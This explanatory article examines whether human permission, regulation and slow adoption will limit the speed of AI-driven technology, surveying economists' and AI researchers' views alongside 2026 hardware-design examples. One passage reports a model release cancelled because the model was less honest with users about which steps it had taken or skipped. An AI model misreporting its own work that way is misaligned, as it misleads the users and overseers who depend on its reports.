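# Human permission and control of resources as limits on the speed of AI-driven technology

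## How a machine-made design becomes a working technology, and where people decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do much of the work of designing devices, computer chips and software, often in a fraction of the time engineers would need. Before a design becomes a technology in use, someone has to choose the project, pay for it, find machines and materials, get permission to build or test it, and persuade people to use it. People make nearly all of these decisions, because they and their institutions own the money, land, power and computers and issue the permits.

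A *human bottleneck* is a step in making or spreading a technology that waits on a person's or an institution's decision, consent or attention. Researchers disagree about how much such steps will matter. Some expect AI to bring *explosive growth*, meaning that the economy grows by roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. This could happen through an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, which then build still more. Others think that laws, budgets and habits will keep growth close to today's rate. The two groups can agree about what AI can design but disagree about what happens to the design afterwards.

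### What AI can now design and prove

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model works directly inside other software instead of only advising a person what to do next. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics problems, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement on that test. Mathematics is also the field where results face the fewest barriers to use. A proof needs checking, but a computer can often do that, and a theorem needs no license or grid connection.

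Chips are further along than most physical products. OpenAI reports in a post on chip design that its model rewrote circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor, with gains in power, performance and area of up to 14% over a heavily optimised baseline. OpenAI counts this as roughly a year of progress made in under five months. The model used chip-design tools from Synopsys to verify that each rewritten circuit still behaved like the original.

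The models do worse on mechanical assemblies and circuit boards. BenchCAD 2.0, an engineering design test, requires a model to reconstruct parts, assemblies and circuit board wiring. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.59 out of 1 on it in October 2026. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo*, an Italian trade report, describes the typical failure as a correctly shaped part in the wrong place. In one rotary clamp, the model put all 36 jaws 22 millimetres out of position. On a board with 101 components, it joined the 3.3-volt line, the 5-volt line and the ground into a single connection, which would short the circuit. A newer model that OpenAI has not released scored 0.875 on the same test, so such faults may not cause delays for long.

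### The steps from idea to use

A project begins when someone decides that a problem is worth working on. In a company this is usually a manager, and in a university it is a researcher and whoever funds the work. AI can suggest problems and draft requirements, but vague requirements produce odd designs. When OpenAI had five of its models design small processors from written requirements, all five scored higher than when they tried to improve existing processors. OpenAI notes that this may be because the models could drop features, such as performance counters, that did little for the test score. A real customer might have wanted those features. At the carmaker Mazda, OpenAI's models generate shapes for the front of a car and simulate the airflow, and Mazda's engineers then judge the results on style and development cost, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo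 de hardware*.

The next step is *resource allocation*, which means deciding who gets money, computing power, land, electricity, materials and laboratory time. Investors and company boards decide about money, landowners about sites, utilities about grid connections, and laboratory heads about bench space. These decisions are separate, so a firm with plenty of money may still have to wait for a power line. Factories add further delays. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, launched Arda, a company whose software helps to automate manufacturing. He says in The News International's *Ex-OpenAI executive Bob McGrew launches Arda to accelerate US manufacturing* that when a design changes, a worker can be retrained in a day, while changing the automation takes three to six months.

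*Permission* is any consent that people must have, by law or in practice, before they build, test or use something, such as a permit, a licence, an ethics committee's approval or an owner's agreement. A *gatekeeper* is a person or body that can give or refuse a permission or a resource, such as a planning board, a drug regulator, a court or a farmer who owns a suitable site. Legislatures can impose a *moratorium*, a legal pause on approving or building a class of projects for a set time.

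The company that makes a technology can also decide whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a working model, because it was less honest with users than its predecessor about which steps it had taken or skipped, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). OpenAI had earlier slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, and it reserved that model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Florida's attorney general also sought outside control, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards that a third party had approved.

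Physical testing reveals problems that a design doesn't show. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, gives a rough idea of how a project's time divides between design and other work. The team took nine months to go from the first circuit code to tapeout, when a finished chip design goes to the factory. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, puts the old norm at 18 months to two years in Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*. The whole project took a little under two years from concept to public reveal, so well over half of it may have fallen outside those nine months. A revised version of the chip delivered up to 25% more performance per watt than the first silicon.

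The last stage is adoption, or *diffusion*, which is the spread of a technology into general use, as distinct from its invention. Customers, employers, hospitals, insurers and millions of individual users make the decisions here. Even a verified improvement can be delayed at this stage. AMD put some of the model's circuit changes into a design it sent for manufacturing and added others to its files for future versions, so buyers will get the second group only when a later chip is released.

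Real projects do not follow these steps in a simple order. A new drug, for instance, needs one permission before the first patient takes it and another before anyone may sell it, with years of testing in between.

### A device designed in under a week

On 3 November 2026 OpenAI published *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, a post about its models' work in mechanical and electrical engineering. The main example is a small voice-controlled device for talking to Codex, the company's programming agent. Two employees made it as a side project to test whether GPT-6 Astra could design a complete electronic product without anyone editing its files by hand. OpenAI's models defined what the device had to do, designed the case and its internal supports, chose the components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. The design took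 less than a week. An outside manufacturer then produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

The two employees did not change the files themselves that week, but they steered each round of the design and checked the results, so the project needed their attention throughout. When the design reached the workshop, it turned out that Astra had not consistently allowed for the manufacturer's limits or for tolerances, the small deviations in size that a part can have and still fit. Astra had also left out details that people needed to assemble the parts, and the design went through several rounds of review and revision.

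Accounts differ on when those rounds took place. Innovation Post puts them before the prototypes, so the "month" would already include them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026), says they were needed to make the device ready for production, which is a later and more demanding standard. If so, the published times leave out some of the work. Either way, most of the time passed after the design was done. Cutting the design week to an hour would have brought the prototypes forward by a few days.

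This was also close to the easiest possible case. OpenAI owned the model and the computers, employed the people who chose the project, and was itself the customer. Nobody had to persuade an investor or a planning board. A few prototypes for a company's own use need little official consent, but an electronic product on general sale must usually meet rules on radio interference and electrical safety. Diario TI found no indication that OpenAI plans to sell the device. The project therefore involved hardly any decisions by outsiders, and its timings are weak evidence of how long those decisions would take.

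The number of designs that need checking is probably rising. OpenAI's hardware teams used 23 times as much model input and output in October 2026 as in February, although the company cautions in Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) that this does not translate directly into productivity. If an engineer still has to check each design and a workshop has to make it, easier design could lengthen the queue for both.

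### Human limits and physical limits

Some delays don't depend on anyone's consent. Cells take time to divide, and concrete hardens over days and weeks. A rough way to separate these delays from human ones is to imagine that everyone with a say agreed at once and gave the project their full attention. The time this would save is the human bottleneck. The rest comes from physical processes or from faults in the design, which better models may remove.

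People often mix the two up, partly because a calendar records only the total time. "Less than a month" for a batch of prototypes includes the time spent making the boards, shipping the parts, and waiting for someone to answer a question.

A clinical trial, in which doctors test a treatment on volunteers, involves both kinds of delay. If a drug is meant to prevent relapse within two years, doctors must watch patients for two years, and no committee can shorten that period. Before the first dose, an ethics committee has to approve the plan and hospitals have to sign contracts. After the trial, a regulator has to review the results. Recruitment involves both kinds of delay because it depends on how many people have the disease and how many of them agree to take part.

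Human rules often determine how much physical time a project needs. A drug trial may finish sooner, in months, if the regulator accepts less certainty and treats an early sign, such as a change in a blood test, as sufficient evidence that the drug works. Concrete is a milder example. Builders conventionally judge it by its strength 28 days after pouring. Chemistry determines how fast it hardens, but engineers could change the day on which they judge it, at some risk.

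The length of a drug trial depends partly on biology and partly on what evidence people have chosen to accept. Regulators ask for trials because nobody can yet predict reliably what a new drug will do in a human body. If AI made such predictions trustworthy, the case for some of the waiting would weaken, but a person or an institution would still have to decide to trust them.

### Where the question came from

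In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, responded to people who expected a "Singularity", a moment when self-improving machines would make progress almost instantaneous. In one scenario he quotes, a new AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by email, and two days later has the ingredients of a machine that builds nanotechnology. Kelly called the belief behind this, that intelligence alone can solve problems, "thinkism". He argued that no mind could work out how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. In his view, physicists a thousand times cleverer would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and even a fast simulation of a cell would need checking in experiments that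 run at the speed of real cells. He expected AI to speed up discovery, perhaps greatly, but not to make it instant.

The protein part of that scenario has fared better than Kelly's tone suggested. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy. But it had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, which fits his point about data, and no cascade of nanomachines followed. The larger gap in the essay is that nearly all of Kelly's limits are physical. A collider also needs governments willing to pay for it, and a trial needs volunteers. Later writers, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, listed human constraints alongside the physical ones.

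The steps from idea to use are *complements*, meaning that a technology needs all of them and more of one helps little without more of the others. The slowest or scarcest step, the *weak link*, limits the output of the whole by an amount that depends on how far the other steps can make up for it. AI has sharply cut design time. The question is which of the remaining steps will stay slow, and whether that will be because physical processes take time or because people who could approve them sooner have reasons, good or bad, to wait.

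## The view that institutions will keep progress near its present pace

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, is the best known of those who expect the economy to keep growing at close to its usual rate. He is roughly as optimistic about the models as the people who work on them, but he has doubts about offices, hospitals, universities and governments.

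### Slow sectors and human bottlenecks

*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) begins with the cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products get cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending. Industries that improve slowly then make up more of the economy and lower its overall growth rate.

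In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, half make chairs and half cut hair. Each worker makes ten chairs or gives ten haircuts a day, so the town gets 500 of each. Then a machine lets a chair-maker produce 100 chairs a day. If the townspeople still want one haircut for every chair, most of the chair-makers have to become barbers. About 91 people now cut hair and nine make chairs, and the town gets roughly 909 chairs and 909 haircuts a day. A tenfold improvement in half the economy has raised total output by 82%. A second tenfold improvement would raise it by only another 9%, because nearly everyone is already a barber. The example assumes that people want chairs and haircuts in fixed proportion. If they would accept extra chairs in place of haircuts, growth would be faster.

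Cowen thinks government, health care, education and nonprofits resemble the barbershop, and in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he estimated that they make up a good half of the American economy. He guessed that organisations which fail to use AI would take about 30 years to disappear and be replaced. He suggests that anyone who doubts this sit in on a university's faculty senate. A little evidence supports him. According to Big Think, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, guessed in October 2025 that just under 10% of US government workers used AI. The pollster Gallup estimated at the time that 40% of Americans used it at work.

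His next reason is that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of drug approval becomes the limit. Cowen also lists slow adopters, employees who hate AI, and energy shortages. He extends this argument with the "O-ring" model (named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger), in which the worst performer sets the output of the whole team. He argues that people will soon be the worst performers in teams of people and AI systems, so much of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste.

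The rest of Cowen's case is mostly historical. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and although he expects AI to spread faster, he thinks the people who build it ignore what economists know about such delays. North American growth has also stayed near 2% a year through centuries of invention and war. Cowen admits he can't explain this, but he warns others who can't explain it not to confidently predict very different growth. Patel replied that a farmer in 2000 BC could have used the same reasoning to rule out 2% growth. Cowen joked that he and the farmer would agree the change was going to take a long time, but this doesn't answer the objection.

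Patel also challenged the cost disease argument itself. Barbers' pay rises because workers are scarce and a barber could make chairs instead. Patel asked why this mechanism would still operate if AI could give every barbershop a thousand extra workers. Cowen replied that the cost disease is one case of a more general rule that when one input becomes abundant, the others limit output more tightly. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because Baumol's mechanism holds only while machines can't cut hair. Once they can, the case for slow growth depends on whatever is still scarce. When Patel asked for specific bottlenecks, Cowen named the people in the audience. He expects opposition to grow as AI starts to change how the world looks, including from people who see the benefits but don't want to live that way.

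### Half a percentage point

Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and calls the figure "very much a guess". He gave it to Patel in 2024 and repeated it in 2025. In May 2026 he gave the same estimate at a conference in New York, saying that AI would lift US growth from 2% to 2.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. He still put the slow part of the economy at 40% to 50% of the total. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a blog post about the same talk, attributes the limit to "human bottlenecks".

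After forty years, an economy growing at 2% a year is 2.2 times its original size, and one growing at 2.5% is 2.7 times. The second is about a fifth larger, a big gain but perhaps not the transformed world that Cowen describes. He may be thinking of the pace of invention instead. He told Patel that a drug that would have taken 20 years might now take ten. If that held for technology in general, inventions would arrive twice as fast while measured growth rose only from 2% to 2.5%. A forecast of modest GDP growth is therefore compatible with technology that advances much faster than it does today.

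Other economists who reject explosive growth expect faster growth than Cowen does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest a baseline of 4–5%, which would be at least twice the recent American rate. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) cites scenarios published by Anthropic, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Cowen's forecast is close to the company's "modest" scenario, and Moll and Imas's baseline is close to its "substantial" one.

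Some writers reach a similar conclusion by looking at individual sectors. The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that rules hold back the enormous housing, energy, transport and health care sectors more than any shortage of ideas does. The Korea Times column *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) estimates more roughly that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20%, because they make up about 20% of the American and British economies. The column assumes that AI will do little for construction or elderly care, which would be doubtful if robots became capable.

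Even if its assumptions are right, the calculation doesn't establish how quickly the gain will arrive. A 20% gain spread over ten years adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. Spread over forty years, it adds slightly less than half a point, which is about what Cowen expects. The effect on annual growth depends less on the size of the sectors than on how quickly the people in them change what they do.

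### From invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give the most detailed account of that change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

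They divide the process into four stages. *Invention* is developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* is developing products that use those methods. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread that follows, which may require new laws, new habits and differently organised firms. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden leap in invention can happen without a leap in the stages that affect the economy.

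Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from uses where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work they collected about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They put this down largely to safety, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation.

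Their example is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. The case is better as an argument for caution than as evidence that hospitals are cautious, since they were using the tool before the fault came to light.

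Self-driving cars fit the argument more closely. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learn through repeated practice, by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of half-trained cars on the road.

For work that isn't dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor point to how little people used the AI tools they had. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. These figures predate the 2026 models and are the part of the case most likely to be out of date.

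Electrification is their main historical parallel. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

Critics doubt that the parallel supports the conclusion. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show that AI is the same sort of thing as earlier technologies. This seems right, since both sides would expect a slow start.

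### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, focuses more on the obstacles to adoption than on its speed. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argues that a lack of intelligence is not the binding constraint on growth, the one that people would have to loosen before anything else helped. He thinks growth depends on making real objects and, like Kevin Kelly in 2008, that no amount of intelligence can replace trial and error with simulation. He also expects shortages of farmland, water, energy and other physical resources if large economies grow at 10% a year.

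In Fukuyama's best example, an engineer at a leading AI company told an audience that advanced AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political. Residents don't want to pay higher charges, unionised water workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. An AI system could understand these obstacles and still have no way to overcome them. Cowen made the same point to Patel about clean water in sub-Saharan Africa.

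The example is strong, but only some of its obstacles depend on cost. If machines could lay pipes in a week for a tenth of the price, the minister would need less money and the shopkeepers would lose less trade, so they might well agree. The gangs and the union would have at least as much reason to resist as before.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain why better office software doesn't end conflicts of this sort. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a *social technology*, a systematic way of arranging relations among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies are older examples. All of them work by simplifying. A price or a census category leaves out most of the facts so that large numbers of people can deal with one another, and whoever chooses the simplification helps decide who gains. When grain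 traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades, the owners of the grain elevators could mix good wheat with poor so that the blend just qualified for the better price, at the farmers' expense.

Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that AI could replace a bureaucracy by carrying out orders faster and more faithfully. Officials spend much of their time choosing between goals that cannot be measured on a common scale. During the Depression, the US agency that ran public works had to weigh stimulating the economy against getting immediate help to the unemployed, and no calculation could settle that choice. A planning board faces the same kind of choice when it weighs a factory against a neighbourhood. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, permission is often slow because people disagree, and faster paperwork would not resolve the disagreement.

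They still expect language models to help with some old problems of administration, such as translating between the jargons of different armed services or finding useful facts scattered across an agency's files. They also expect factions to fight over how these tools are used. Unlike Cowen, they decline to predict how fast anything will happen, so they support his account of institutions but not his numerical prediction.

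### Regrettable delay and useful delay

Cowen considers most of the delay wasteful. He wants the drug regulator to "get its act together", and he told his New York audience that universities complain about cheating when they should ask why they still set tasks that students will soon leave to AI. He takes slow institutions as given when planning for the future, but he thinks they keep people from living longer and richer lives.

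Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the delay protects people. They say societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. They also expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without human checks, and they regard the resulting risk as a useful brake. But they don't defend every rule. They cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's complaint about a "procedure fetish" in American government, and the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology at enormous cost.

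They add that rules can speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Cowen and the two computer scientists could therefore agree on a forecast but disagree about which rules to repeal.

Slow diffusion also protects people against only some dangers. In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. For attacks, they rely instead on the argument that defenders can use the same tools and that governments should invest in withstanding attacks.

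### What would count against the view, and the results of 2026

Cowen prefers to check his view against markets. If investors expected rapid growth, he argues, share prices and real interest rates (interest after inflation) would reflect it, and in early 2025 he thought they did not. The argument is clearest for interest rates, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Share prices are harder to interpret. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that people worried about dangerous AI have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that this advice paid off. A few years of American growth well above 2.5% would also be strong evidence against Cowen's view.

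Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns what happens after invention. They look instead at how quickly AI is adopted in consequential work, and in 2025 they knew of no case where adoption had been rapid, even where no regulation limited it. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and lasting lead over the best human forecasters would contradict the forecasting prediction, but a tie would not. They discount persuasion experiments in which people give up only a small sum.

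Fukuyama doesn't propose a test of his view, but it would be harder to defend if a few cities got clean water because of AI without any change in their politics. Farrell and Shalizi's claim would look weaker if an agency handed its decisions to AI and the people who lost out accepted the results.

The 2026 results have not changed any of their views very much. In May, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, and that without the code or the logs nobody could tell how much the agents had copied. They accepted that agents can now work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. Narayanan gave a broader answer in July in his keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work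 on?* According to his summary of the talk, the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he wrote, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The guide had already noted in a footnote that self-improving AI would make the whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

Others answer that the gains are narrow. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, accepts that AI has become impressive at mathematics and coding but finds little sign that it has improved most other jobs. Total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen either, though the post says economists would expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. That prediction assumes that customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper, and that firms need people to produce it.

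US productivity figures showed little sign of a boom at the start of 2026. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that output per hour grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how intensively people and machines are used grew just 0.2% over the year. These numbers fit the slow view, but they predate the strongest models of 2026, and those who hold that view expect the effects of those models to take years to appear.

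### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike an electric motor, AI can do some of the work of redesigning a factory to use it, training the staff and filling in the forms, so earlier technologies are a doubtful guide to the pace of AI-driven progress. Patel made a similar argument to Cowen, saying that AI systems would be tirelessly conscientious and would write the best report the drug regulator had ever seen.

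Cowen agreed that they would be smart and conscientious, but said that the clinical trials and the regulator would still be there at the end. He had just described a mid-ranking university's committee on using AI in teaching. He said it would produce its report without delay, but he plainly did not expect much to come of it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that the main limits lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems can't remove them. They say that earlier software had already sped up many of the steps that AI now speeds up, and that regulation or other outside constraints hold back the slow ones. In law and scientific research, they say, rivals use the time they save to compete harder.

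These replies work better where a step is slow because people want different things than where it is slow because people have not yet learned what to do. Electrification was delayed largely for the second reason. Factory owners spent decades finding out by trial and error how to lay out a building for electric power, and a capable AI might have shortened the search considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each firm may have to learn it separately. But whether an AI system could pick up such knowledge by working inside a firm for months depends on how good the system is, and their argument was supposed to hold however good AI became.

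## The view that the limits will be worked around or overridden

Most people who expect AI to bring rapid technological change agree with Cowen that institutions are slow, but they doubt that this will hold technology back for long. They have two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is that AI will help people *work around* a limit by making consent easier to give or unnecessary. If a company convinces a drug regulator that a computer model predicts toxicity as well as animal tests do, the regulator can stop requiring the animal tests. The other is that powerful interests will *override* a limit. A government may repeal the rule, or firms may evade it, even though people still object.

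Evidence that the limits will be worked around is only weak evidence that they will be overridden, and vice versa, because the two depend on different things. A workaround depends on what worries the gatekeepers and whether better technology can resolve it, while overriding depends on how much other people stand to gain and how easily they can get past a refusal.

### Amodei's five limits

The best-known account of how AI could work around these limits is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would still slow it down. He treats intelligence as a complement to other inputs, as pilots are to planes, and wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

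He lists five limits. Kevin Kelly described two of them in 2008, the speed of the outside world and missing data. The third is that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and the fourth is that physical laws rule some things out. The fifth, which he calls "constraints from humans", covers laws, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, although all three work.

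Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first. He thinks it will find ways around them over time, although they will never disappear completely. He assumes that a well-designed AI would not break laws or harm people, so it would have to use methods that people accept. For clinical trials, he suggests improving the trial system, creating jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, and improving the science until human trials become cheaper or less necessary. AI could do most of the scientific work, but only a legislature can create such a jurisdiction, and regulators would still have to accept the results.

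Amodei's main prediction is that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that smarter researchers would make such discoveries much faster. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because researchers need several rounds of experiments that each take time.

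Amodei is not very worried about clinical trials in this essay. He thinks they are slow largely because many test drugs that barely work, and a small benefit shows up only in a large study. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect twice as large takes about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei suggests that a delay of about a year per drug would still allow radical change within a decade. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Cowen quoted the passage about planes and pilots and gave more weight than Amodei to human imperfections and existing institutions and laws.

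Amodei now sounds more worried about regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he put the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years, and warned that without reforms AI would "simply jam or overload this system". If that figure held, a drug could reach patients within ten years of powerful AI arriving only if it entered the pipeline in the first two or three. He still expects very effective drugs to move faster without any reform. But he wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity, or simulated comparison groups in place of some trial volunteers. His workaround therefore depends on officials acting before large numbers of new drugs arrive, and he complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act.

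He supports some limits. He proposes that the US government should be able to block the release of an AI model that fails safety tests, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. His complaint about slow regulation concerns the drugs, energy sources and materials that AI might help to invent.

In the 2024 essay, Amodei also observes that individuals usually adopt new health and consumer technologies eventually, even when protests against them are popular. The technologies that stay blocked, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. If he is right, people could work around limits on a phone app much sooner than limits on a power line.

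### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quantify a similar idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. The AI figure combines a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability with a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computers available to run it. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at roughly the AI rate.

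To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

g = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that 100 times the effort produces only about 30 times the progress. The exponent −2.4 allows for people finding the easy ideas first, so that each time technology doubles, the same effort brings only about a fifth as much growth.

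If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 1.25% a year. To make technology grow ten times faster, effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. After ten years, it would be about 620 times its original level. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten million-fold over the decade, which is far more than needed.

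The margin depends on how well thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add laboratory equipment and physical labour to the formula in the usual way, the initial jump has to be less than four times larger. In a harsher version, which they credit to Phil Trammell in a footnote, researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow only about 13 times faster than today, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear".

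Proponents of this view also argue that slow fields need not hold back the average rate of progress. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might together produce a century's worth of progress. That may be true, but the progress would be unusually concentrated in fields where researchers need hardly anyone's permission.

Permission doesn't appear in the formula. The authors take their exponents from estimates based on total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its workers and machines. An invention raises that measure only when people use it. Applying the formula to AI therefore assumes that adoption will speed up about as much as research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for lags of a few years, which they say would delay the century in a decade without preventing it.

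Their forecast is explicitly conditional on AI developers continuing to scale up their systems "without collectively agreeing to slow down". Such an agreement is the most direct way people could slow the technology. The forecast assumes there won't be one, so it can't be evidence that people won't slow the technology this way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat slow human decisions mainly as a danger. They compare the accelerated decade to a world in which technology advances at its usual speed but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect people would make worse decisions because they would have less time to understand what was happening. This is plausible for weapons or software, which can spread before anyone has decided what to do about them. But a factory that needs planning consent can't be built until the planning board approves it, so slow decisions would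 delay it.

### Factories that build factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they label a rough research note, describes how rapid growth could reach the physical economy in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over.

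In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, so the whole system can reproduce itself. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half the value of its buildings and machines, which suggests that such a system could double in about two years. Allowing for round-the-clock work and better management, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first doublings would take about a year, though at one point they say "a few years". In the third stage, tiny machines build almost any structure that physics allows. Because fruit fly populations can double in days, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

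Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation only in passing. They note that the spread of AI-directed labour will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors", that people may choose not to automate all physical work, and that "human bottlenecks" may keep growth below its technical maximum. They don't estimate how large any of these effects would be. The first stage may be the most affected, although it needs the least new machinery, because millions of people would have to accept being filmed at work and told by an AI what to do next.

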